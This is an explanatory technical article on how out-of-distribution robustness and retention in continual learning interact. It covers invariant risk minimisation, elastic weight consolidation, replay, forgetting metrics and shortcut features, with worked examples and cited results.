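# Trade-offs between out-of-distribution robustness and retaining performance in continual learning

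## What each goal asks of a model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation and continual learning both deal with data that change. OOD generalisation requires a model to perform well on test data from a distribution absent from its training. Continual learning requires a model to learn a sequence of tasks or distributions, with little or no access to earlier data, while keeping its performance on the old ones. A method that helps with one goal may help or harm the other.

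Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. OOD generalisation requires the model to work at a second hospital, with different scanners and patients, before it has been trained on images from there. Continual learning begins when engineers train the model further on the second hospital's images, and it requires the updated model to classify the first hospital's images as well as it did before. A model that does this can still be worse than it was before the update at classifying images from a new scanner at the first hospital.

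### Performing well on unseen distributions

Most of this research deals with supervised learning, in which a model f maps an input x, such as an image, to a predicted label y. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the prediction is, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make the loss small. The ordinary procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool the n training examples and choose the f with the lowest average loss,

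R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The true risk, a model's expected loss on new examples, is what matters in use. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is justified because the average training loss approaches the true risk given enough training data, but this holds only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution (ID) when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of its inputs and labels matches that of the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs.

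The joint distribution of inputs and labels can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays fixed. For example, a classifier trained on images of dogs only on grass may be shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and the correct label is still "dog". Under what Tamang and colleagues call semantic shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, as when the same symptoms begin to indicate a different illness because a new virus is circulating. They also count new classes as semantic shift, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. OOD detection is a separate problem, since a detector only has to flag an unfamiliar input, whereas a model that generalises has to predict its label correctly.

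ERM often fails under shift because it uses whatever predicts the label in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network can reach a low training loss by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which means its relation to the label is the same in every location.

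*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measures the effect with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained with ERM classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

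To state the aim of OOD generalisation exactly, Arjovsky and colleagues divide data into environments. An environment is one source or condition of data, such as a hospital, a year or a camera, with its own distribution. Writing R_e(f) for the expected loss in environment e, the aim is to minimise

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), taken over all environments e in E_all.

E_all includes environments that supplied no training data, so nobody can compute this maximum. A small regression problem from the same paper shows why the natural substitute, the largest risk among the training environments, may not be enough.

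In the problem, an input X₁ has variance σ², the target Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second input X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Because X₂ is a nearly clean copy of Y, least-squares regression gives it a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. If the two environments contribute equally to a pooled dataset, the fitted rule gives X₁ the weight 1/16 and X₂ the weight 15/16. Its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments, while the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone has errors of 10 and 20. But only the rule based on X₁ has a bounded worst-case error, because a new environment may set X₂ to any value, however large. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimising the largest training risk leads to a stationary point of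 some weighted average of the training risks. Here, no reweighting removes X₂ from the fitted rule, because using X₂ lowers the error in both training environments.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) follows this worst-case approach by dividing the training data into known groups and minimising the average loss of the group where it is highest. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% under standard settings and to 84.6% with a much stronger penalty on large weights. The stronger penalty mattered because a network that fits every training example leaves no group with a high training loss to improve. Reweighting can work on Waterbirds because a few training images contradict the shortcut, but the regression problem has no such examples.

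Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues propose, adds a different requirement. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. The same w must be optimal in every training environment at once. For common loss functions this means that a given feature value goes with the same expected label everywhere, which is true of the cow's shape and false of the pasture. Solving the problem in this form is hard, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

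minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole predictor and R_e(Φ) is its loss in environment e. With equal amounts of data per environment, the sum of these losses is the ERM objective. The number w is a dummy multiplier on the predictions, fixed at 1. The gradient ∇_w R_e(w·Φ) is the rate at which the loss in environment e would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down, so zero means no small rescaling would help there. The gradient is squared separately for each environment, so positive and negative values both add to the penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty; at λ = 0 only the ERM objective remains.

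In the regression problem, with squared error, the pooled rule has a gradient of about +0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second. These cancel when added, which is why ERM converges to the pooled rule, but their squares sum to 0.69. The rule based on X₁ has a gradient of zero in both environments. Its summed loss is 30, against 1.9 for the pooled rule, so the invariant rule scores better than the pooled rule on the IRM objective only when λ exceeds about 41. Invariance reduces ID performance here, and λ determines how much of that reduction the designer accepts. IRM does not always find the invariant features in practice, and Lesort (2022) found in *Continual Feature Selection* that it performed poorly on a sequence of tasks with planted shortcuts.

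### Learning in sequence

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as incrementally accumulating knowledge from data whose distribution changes over time. Neural networks do this badly. When a network trains on task A and then on task B, the updates that lower the loss on B move the weights away from the values that suited A, and performance on A drops quickly. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

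The usual reference point for continual learning is joint training, which means training on all tasks' data together. Joint training takes a lot of compute and is impossible when the old data are gone. Even so, according to van de Ven and colleagues, companies tend to retrain whole networks from scratch periodically, because updating an existing network often gives unsatisfactory results even when the old data are included.

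Freezing a model's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the model from learning the new task. The difficulty is combining stability, the ability to keep old performance, with plasticity, the ability to learn new material. The value of stability also depends on what comes next. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that retention can use up capacity without benefit when future data are unrelated to past data.

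Continual learning problems differ in what the model must work out at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST, a benchmark that groups the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and presents their images one pair at a time.

- In task-incremental learning the model receives the task's identity along with the input. Told that an image belongs to the pair 0 and 1, it only has to choose between those two.
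- In domain-incremental learning the possible answers stay the same and the inputs change. The model must say whether a digit is even or odd, without being told which pair it comes from.
- In class-incremental learning the set of answers grows. After the last pair the model must choose among all ten digits, including digits that never appeared together in training.

The domain-incremental setting is the closest to OOD generalisation. Examples include learning to drive in one kind of weather after another and the case of the two hospitals. But a domain-incremental learner trains on each domain before it is tested there.

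*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tracks a model through such a sequence by testing it on every task each time it finishes training on one. The results form a matrix with one row per checkpoint and one column per task. The numbers below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B | Accuracy on task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
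| After training on B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| After training on C | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (0.66 + 0.78 + 0.87)/3 = 0.77. This average can hide forgetting. On two tasks, a model that learned only the first perfectly and one that remembers only the second perfectly both average 50% if they score zero on the other task. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures forgetting separately, as the best accuracy a task reached at any earlier checkpoint minus its accuracy now. Task A has lost 0.92 − 0.66 = 0.26 and task B 0.88 − 0.78 = 0.10, so average forgetting is 0.18. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, backward transfer, compares the last row with the accuracy just after each task's training, and gives (−0.24 − 0.10)/2 = −0.17. The two measures differ slightly in size because accuracy on A rose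 from 0.90 to 0.92 while the model trained on B, and backward transfer leaves out that gain.

Chaudhry and colleagues measure both forgetting and intransigence, which is a measure of lost plasticity. Intransigence is the accuracy of a jointly trained reference model on the newest task minus the sequential learner's accuracy on that task. If joint training reached 0.91 on task C and the sequential learner reached 0.87, intransigence would be 0.04. Some theoretical work instead averages error over the whole sequence.

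The cells above the diagonal record the model's accuracy on tasks it has not yet trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use them to compute forward transfer by subtracting an untrained network's accuracy on each task from the model's accuracy just before it trains on that task. These cells are the closest part of the matrix to an OOD test, but studies that report only average accuracy and forgetting do not use them.

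Measured forgetting also depends on how the experimenter divides the training stream into tasks. Korte and colleagues trained a small "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network whose weights drifted along a smooth path. They divided the same path into fewer or more tasks while keeping the computing budget fixed. With more tasks, the student ended with higher loss on parts of the path unlike the final task and lower loss on parts similar to it, even much earlier ones. Presenting the tasks in reverse order reversed the pattern. Forgetting scores are therefore hard to compare between methods tested on differently divided streams.

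### Four ways to limit forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, restrains the weights directly. Let θᵢᴬ be the value of weight i at the end of task A. During training on task B the network minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)².

The first term is the ordinary loss on B. The second charges each weight for the square of its distance from its old value, as if a spring held it there. λ sets how much the old task counts overall, and Fᵢ sets the stiffness of the individual spring. Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, for which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the formula

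Fᵢ = E[ (∂ log p(y|x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)² ].

The Fisher information for weight i is the average squared sensitivity of the label's log-probability to a small change in that weight. Weights that hardly affect the predictions on task A have only a small penalty for changing, so they can still be used to learn task B.

The penalty comes from a probabilistic argument. If the two datasets are independent, the log-probability of the weights given both equals, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of B's data plus the log-probability of the weights given A's data. The last term contains all the information from task A, and EWC approximates it using a Gaussian centred on the old weights, with precision F. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on digit images with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. An equal penalty on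 every weight preserved more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduces a method, LwF, that constrains the model's outputs rather than its weights. Before training on a new task, LwF runs the new images through the old network and records the probabilities it assigns to the old tasks' labels. Training then combines two losses, one for the correct labels of the new task and one for departures from the recorded probabilities. The main advantage of LwF is that it needs no old images. However, it preserves the old behaviour only on the new images, which Li and Hoiem acknowledge may be a poor sample of the old task's inputs.

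Replay stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training, so the total loss is the loss on current data plus the loss on replayed data. This approximates joint training with a fraction of the old dataset. Van de Ven and colleagues explain in their 2024 chapter that small amounts of replay can be enough, because learning something is usually harder than not forgetting it. Replay requires storage and repeated computation, and in some applications it raises a privacy problem. For example, a hospital may have no right to keep old scans for this purpose.

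Methods in the fourth family give each task its own parameters. Progressive Neural Networks, an early example that Li and Hoiem discuss, leave the original weights unchanged and add new units for each task, connected to the layer beneath. Performance on old tasks cannot drop, but the network grows with each new task, and using the right units requires identifying the task at test time.

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias compared all four approaches on Split MNIST, using separate small networks to represent the last approach. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five pairs of digits.

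| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training, no protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

When the model is told which task it is doing, nearly every method works, and separate networks do as well as the more elaborate methods, so a high score in the first column is weak evidence for any of them. In the class-incremental column, EWC and LwF barely improve on using no protection against forgetting. The researchers attribute this to the network never learning to tell 1 from 2 when it preserves the distinction between 0 and 1 while learning to separate 2 from 3. Replay avoids this problem by training on old and new classes together.

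The middle column matters most for comparing with OOD generalisation, and replay leads by a wide margin there too. The methods ranked in the same order on Split CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark of small colour photographs in ten groups of classes. In its domain-incremental version, EWC reached 21.7%, LwF 29.5% and replay 39.0%, compared with 46.9% for joint training. Both benchmarks use small networks and artificial divisions of existing datasets, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

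### What each field scores

All of these accuracies are measured on new examples from distributions the network had already trained on, as is normal in continual learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the problem on the assumption that each task's training and test data follow the same distribution. The forgetting measure rests on the same assumption, since it compares two ID accuracies on one test set. In OOD research, the decisive test uses an environment that contributed no training data, and a high ID score doesn't count in a model's favor if the model relies on a shortcut.

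An experimenter can give every task a second test set, with the same task under changed conditions, and compute forgetting on both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after training on task B a model still scores 0.90 on the ID test of task A, as it did before, but its accuracy on photographs of the same objects in poor light has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. Forgetting is zero on ID data and 0.20 on shifted data, but the standard matrix covers only the ID data.

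This omission affects recent claims about large pretrained models. Several studies of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, reported almost no forgetting when the models learned new tasks in sequence. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that none of those studies examined how robust the learned tasks were under OOD conditions.

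## When the two goals agree and when they conflict

When accuracy falls on an old task, the model may have lost a useful feature, which makes it less robust, or stopped using a shortcut, which makes it more robust. The forgetting score can be the same in both cases.

### An example with colour and shape

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with colour added as a shortcut. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A model that classifies perfectly by shape is therefore right 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the final label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

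Arjovsky and colleagues trained on both environments at once. We can turn their dataset into a continual learning problem by treating the 90% environment as task A, the 80% environment as task B, and the test environment as a stand-in for deployment. Two simple rules have these accuracies, in per cent.

| Rule | Task A | Task B | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour | 90 | 80 | 10 |
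| Predict from shape | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Suppose a model uses the colour rule after tasks A and B, and then trains on a task C whose digits have random colours. On C, the colour rule is right half the time and the shape rule is still right 75% of the time, so ordinary training moves the model to the shape rule. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on A and from 80% to 75% on B, which is 15 points of forgetting on A and 5 on B by Chaudhry and colleagues' measure. Its accuracy in deployment rises from 10% to 75%. Freezing the model's weights after B would prevent the forgetting but leave its deployment accuracy at 10%.

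Tasks A and B give the model no reason to prefer shape. Code colour and shape as +1 or −1, according to the label each points to. Once the label is fixed, colour and shape are independent of each other, so the best prediction adds up the evidence from each:

log-odds of the label = w_colour × colour + w_shape × shape.

The best weight for colour is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in task A and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in task B. The best weight for shape is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. Colour has the larger weight in each task, so it determines the prediction for every image where the two disagree, and shape affects only the model's confidence.

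Trained networks behaved much as this calculation predicts. With ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues' network reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. With IRM, training accuracy fell to 70.8% and test accuracy rose to 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images scored about 73% in both training and test.

The conflict in this example depends on the flipped labels. If shape always matched the label, the shape rule would score 100% everywhere, and switching to it would raise accuracy on A and B as well. Arjovsky and colleagues call this the realisable case, in which some available predictor makes no errors in any environment. ERM can then find the invariant solution, though it may need data from many environments. Training may still favour a shortcut that is simpler than the true signal. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR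 Model* (2026) proves this for a small problem where the true label depends on a combination of two inputs. During training, the simpler spurious feature eventually suppresses the true one.

### Three kinds of change

How much robustness and retention conflict depends on what changes between environments. They largely agree when only the inputs change and the relation between input and label stays fixed, as when a dog classifier is shown a dog in a raincoat. One function is then correct in every environment, and each new environment supplies examples of it at new inputs, so a model that learns these examples while keeping its old performance handles a wider range of inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that predicting human annotations from images is often a problem of this kind, because annotators apply much the same judgement in every environment. Predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray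 may not be, because the label was not produced from the image.

Even when the relation between inputs and outputs stays fixed, a model may predict poorly on inputs far from its training data. A model too simple to fit the relation everywhere also has to give up accuracy on some inputs to gain it on others. For example, the best straight-line fit to y = x² is y = x − 1/6 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and y = 3x − 13/6 when they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. A linear model trained on the lower range and then on the higher one will lose accuracy on the lower range, although the relation never changed.

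Colored MNIST is different because the relation between colour and label varies while the relation between shape and label does not. With a shortcut like this, retaining performance on earlier tasks can preserve a colour rule that the model must discard to be robust. But this depends on the order of the tasks. If the model trains on task C first, it learns the shape rule, and later training on task A moves it to the colour rule. Accuracy then falls from 75% to 50% on C and from 75% to 10% in deployment, so a method that prevents forgetting would also protect robustness.

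The relation between inputs and labels can also change, as when a new virus causes symptoms that used to indicate another illness. No fixed predictor can then be fully accurate on both the old and the new data. Suppose two periods have the same inputs and two possible labels, but the correct label has changed for a fraction q of the inputs. Any fixed predictor is wrong about each of those inputs in one of the periods, so its accuracies in the two periods add up to at most 2 − q. If q is 0.2, a predictor that is perfect on the old period scores 80% on the new one, and no fixed predictor can score above 90% on both. This limit applies to any robust model that does not adapt. Adaptation can raise accuracy on the new period, but a model that was perfect on the old one must then lose accuracy there, unless its input includes the date or some other sign of which period applies.

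Arjovsky and colleagues leave such changes out of E_all, the set of environments where an invariant predictor must work. These environments may differ in how the inputs arise and, within limits, in how noisy the label is, but the expected label given its direct causes must stay the same. *Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) describes an alternative, called tracking, for problems outside these limits. A model that keeps learning can perform well on the current part of the data while doing worse on distant parts, and this sometimes works better than any single fixed predictor. Such a model would do poorly on a standard forgetting score. Data that drift over many years can combine all three kinds of change.

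A lower score on an old task is not enough to determine which kind of change caused it. The model may still have the knowledge it seems to have lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost capability and that brief training on a few old examples can undo some forgetting. Detecting a shortcut requires test data in which the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) adds two tests for reliance on spurious features, one for skin tone and one for injected noise.

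### How protection against forgetting can preserve a shortcut

Lesort argues that EWC works against robustness when the model solved the old task with a shortcut. The weights that carry the shortcut then have high Fisher information, so EWC strongly penalizes changes to them.

A very small network illustrates the argument. Let colour reach the output through two weights in a row, a and b, and let shape reach it through two others, c and d:

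log-odds of the label = a·b × colour + c·d × shape.

Suppose that after task A the network relies on colour, with a = b = 1.48, and hardly uses shape, with c = d = 0.1. Its predictions are about 90% confident. The Fisher information of a is b² × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.20, and that of c is d² × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.0009. EWC therefore penalises a change to the colour weight a about 220 times as heavily as an equal change to the shape weight c.

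The network can still learn shape from later tasks, because the shape weights are almost free to change, but this alone may not change its predictions. If c·d rises to 1.10 while a·b stays near 2.20, colour still decides every image on which the two disagree, and accuracy in deployment remains 10%. The product a·b has to fall below c·d, which the penalty discourages.

Other methods can preserve a shortcut too. LwF trains the network to reproduce its old outputs, including those that depended on colour. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory uses stored examples to choose updates that do not reduce performance on earlier tasks. But replacing the colour rule with the shape rule must raise the loss on task A, from 0.33 to 0.56 under the usual logarithmic loss. Lesort observes that much continual learning research treats any increase in the old loss as harmful, although reaching a more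 general solution may require one.

Experiments give this argument partial support. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) found that a shortcut from an earlier task affected a later task more when the method favoured stability, while a shortcut from the later task affected the earlier one more when the method favoured plasticity. Reducing the protection of earlier learning is therefore not a general remedy.

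Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, also argue that penalties and replay can entrench shortcuts, but they did not find greater reliance on a shortcut in their experiment. They trained networks on eight groups of image classes and then on four new groups, two of which had a magenta patch in the corner of every image. Covering the patch lowered the accuracy of a network trained only on the new groups from 62.8% to 60.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. It raised the accuracy of a continual learner using replay from 60.1% to 67.6%, so the patch had been hindering that network. Because the patch appeared only in the second phase of training, the experiment did not test whether these methods preserve a shortcut learned earlier.

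### Why invariance requires several environments

Robust methods identify shortcuts by comparing environments. In the colour example, the best weight for colour differs between tasks A and B, while the best weight for shape does not. A method that sees only task B's data can learn that both features are predictive, but not that colour, the stronger one, is a shortcut.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) cannot identify invariant features from a single environment. A model that minimises the loss in that environment already has an IRM penalty of zero, so IRM has the same solution as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A continual learner without stored data has only one environment available at each step, because it cannot compute the gradient for task A while training on task B. Javed and colleagues therefore describe IRM as incompatible with online learning, in which a model learns continually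 from a stream of data.

Two environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculate how many IRM needs in a simple classification problem. Each example has invariant features, whose distribution given the label is the same everywhere, and d_e spurious features, whose means and variance depend on the environment. The calculation assumes the following:

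- All the features follow Gaussian distributions once the label is fixed.
- The input is a linear mixture of the features, from which a linear function can recover them.
- The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments and knows which environment each example came from.

Under these assumptions, and some mild conditions that rule out coincidences, the best solution to linear IRM uses only the invariant features if and only if E > d_e. If E ≤ d_e, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

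An example with two spurious features shows why. Suppose both have variance 1, and their means for the label +1 are (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in another, with the signs reversed for the label −1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but the sum of the two features has mean 4 and variance 2 in both, so the best classifier gives it the same weight, 2 × 4/2 = 4. The sum therefore appears invariant, and using it lowers the training error. A third environment with means (1, 1) would show that the sum is not invariant, because the best weight there is 2. In general, each new environment rules out one more dimension of such combinations, so a problem with hundreds of spurious dimensions would need hundreds of environments.

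Colored MNIST has one spurious dimension and two training environments, so IRM's success there fits this count, even though the data are not Gaussian and the network is not linear. For non-linear mixtures of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. Some predictors match the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and have almost no IRM penalty, but behave like the ERM solution in environments far enough from the training environments. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not how often training finds them.

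The requirement E > d_e is a limit of IRM, not of the problem itself. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam et al., 2023) shows that in the same linear setting, comparing covariances can find the invariant features from two environments, provided the variance of the spurious features differs between them. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) gives another algorithm for linear data, and the number of environments it requires grows more slowly than the number of spurious dimensions. In principle, a continual learner could store means and covariances instead of old examples. This would be harder with a neural network, because the statistics of its internal features become outdated when the weights change.

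IRM also has practical limits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour was the invariant feature and shape the spurious one. Real datasets often lack the environment labels that IRM needs. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) addresses this by dividing the data into the groups that most strongly violate invariance for a reference classifier, then running an invariant method on them. This can help only if the shortcut varies enough in the available data.

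### Features that predict the label in only one task

Training on one task at a time can also produce shortcuts that would not exist in the full dataset. Lesort calls these local spurious features. A feature is discriminative for a class if it correlates much more strongly with that class than with any other. A local spurious feature is discriminative within one task but not across the whole sequence. For instance, colour separates cars from bikes in a task where all the cars are red and all the bikes are white, but not once later tasks add white cars and red bikes.

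| Type of feature | Predicts the label in the current task | Predicts it across the sequence | Predicts it in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local spurious | Yes | No | No |

Local spurious features can arise even when the complete training data and the test data have the same distribution. They are especially likely in class-incremental learning, where the usefulness of a feature depends on which classes the model has to separate. Wheels distinguish cars from birds, but they are not enough once a later task introduces trucks. There is no way to know from the first task's data which features will remain useful.

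Accuracy across the whole sequence can be poor because the model selected inadequate features in the first place, rather than because it forgot. Lesort found a large drop in accuracy even with the old weights frozen, so preserving those weights more carefully would not help.

### How a sequence can expose shortcuts

Sequential data can also help expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may stop working as the sequence continues. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) uses changes over time in place of labelled environments, and assumes that the label's dependence on its causes stays fixed. Most training procedures shuffle the data, which destroys this information.

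Javed and colleagues use it to detect shortcuts without storing old data. Their model learns continually from the most recent example and records how much each feature's weight varies around its running average. The weight of a feature with a stable relation to the label settles, while the weight of a shortcut keeps moving because the shortcut's relation to the label changes. In the colour example, the best weight for colour would move between 2.20 and 1.39 while the weight for shape stayed at 1.10. The method gradually switches off features whose weights vary more than average.

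Javed and colleagues tested their method on an online version of Colored MNIST in which colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, switching about once every 10,000 steps over a million steps. Ordinary online learning reached 85.0% accuracy in this setting but only 10.0% when colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. Under these reversed colours, the new method matched a version of IRM that knew the hidden environments and scored 75.0%. The sequence therefore contained the information needed to reject colour, but ordinary training did not use it. When the data were shuffled, their measure no longer identified the shortcut. The test was easy in some respects, since the model received the digit and the colour as separate inputs and did not have to learn them from pixels. The method also depends on the shortcut changing during training. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of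 the time throughout, its weight would have been as stable as the weight of shape.

Replay lets the model compare examples from different tasks again, and Lesort recommends it against local spurious features. But it does not remove a shortcut that predicts the label well across the combined old and new data. With equal amounts of data from tasks A and B, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so the most accurate rule still uses colour.

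Adding task C, with its random colours, can change this. If C makes up a fraction r of the mixture and A and B share the rest equally, colour predicts the label correctly in (85 − 35r)% of cases. This falls below the shape rule's 75% when r is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. Replay therefore preserves the shortcut unless C's share is larger than that, in which case the model does best to adopt the shape rule, with the same 15 and 5 points of measured forgetting. Replay also lets a method compute the IRM penalty on several tasks at once, which gives it a way to reject colour even when colour is the better predictor on average.

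Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that it is often hard to estimate in advance how much replay a model needs. Their alternative keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights after each environment and penalises departures from it in the next, while also applying IRM's condition. They tested it on Colored MNIST, with the training environments in sequence and the colours reversed at test time. Existing continual learning methods, including EWC, scored below 25%, and the new method exceeded 45%. This is a large improvement, but random guessing would score 50% and the shape rule 75%, so the model relied less on colour but still did not use shape well.

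## Mathematical results on when retained knowledge helps or harms

Forgetting scores leave out the errors a model makes between checkpoints, while it is still learning. Some mathematical analyses include those errors and show that keeping old data in training can lower a model's total error when tasks are short and raise it when tasks are long. Other analyses, mostly of linear regression, derive how much a model forgets when training does nothing to preserve its performance on old tasks.

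### Counting the errors made during learning

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging a continual learner by its average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation. In supervised learning, the reward can be the accuracy of each new prediction. Their running example is a model that predicts the next day's electricity price. Remembering old prices helps under this objective only if it improves later predictions, so forgetting something that never becomes relevant again does not lower the average reward.

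To make this exact, Kumar and colleagues consider an idealised learner that makes the best possible prediction from whatever its memory contains. Let H be the full history of observations, U the contents of memory and Y the next label. Compared with a learner that remembers everything, the idealised learner has an expected extra logarithmic loss of

I(Y; H | U),

which is the information about the next label that the history contains and the memory lacks. Kumar and colleagues prove that this loss is the sum of two kinds of error. Forgetting is useful information that the memory once held and then lost. Implasticity is useful information in an observation that never entered the memory. Neither includes information that later observations supply again.

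By this definition, a drop in accuracy on old tasks is not always forgetting. In the colour example, switching to the shape rule lowered accuracy on tasks A and B, but Kumar and colleagues would not count this as forgetting if colours stay random from task C onwards. They assume that the learner uses its memory perfectly, so their analysis leaves out the difficulty of training a neural network on changing data.

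### Replay compared with a fresh start

Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, study how actual training procedures perform on a finite version of this objective. Their average lifelong error is the expected error on the next observation, averaged over all T steps of the model's life:

ALE = (1/T) Σₙ E[ ℓ(model at step n, observation n + 1) ].

They compare two learners that make the same number of updates with batches of the same size.

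- Joint-task learning trains on a mixture of all tasks so far, weighted by their durations, and carries its weights over from one task to the next. It amounts to replay with unlimited storage.
- Independent-task learning trains only on the current task and resets its weights at the start of each one.

Transfer efficiency is the independent learner's average error on a task minus the joint learner's, so it is positive when joint-task learning does better. If each learner's error would settle at a stable level given enough time, transfer efficiency splits exactly into

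TE = −I + (δ_independent − δ_joint).

The instability I is the joint learner's settled error on the current task minus the independent learner's. It is the lasting added error from continuing to fit old tasks. Each transient error δ is the average amount by which a learner's error exceeds its own settled level during the task. It is large when the learner starts far from a good solution.

In a made-up example, a learner has a single weight θ, and its error is the squared distance from θ to the current task's optimum. That optimum was 3 for the old task and is 4 for the new one. Each update halves the distance between θ and the value the learner is training towards.

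A replay learner that weights the two tasks equally starts at 3 and trains towards 3.5. Its error on the new task falls from 1 towards 0.25, for a total of about 0.25N + 1.33 over N steps. A learner reset to 0 starts with an error of 16 but approaches the new task's correct value, so its total error never exceeds about 21.33. The two totals are equal at N = 80, so replay has the lower total error only on tasks shorter than that.

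Lanzillotta and colleagues call this break-even point the critical task duration. For tasks of equal length it is

N* = (Δ_independent − Δ_joint) / I,

where Δ is a learner's total transient error over one task and all three quantities are averages across tasks. In the example this gives (21.33 − 1.33)/0.25 = 80. The result requires the total transient error to grow more slowly than the task's length, which follows if the learner's error converges. It also requires a positive average instability. If fitting the old tasks does not raise the settled error on the new one, the formula gives no length at which replay must become harmful.

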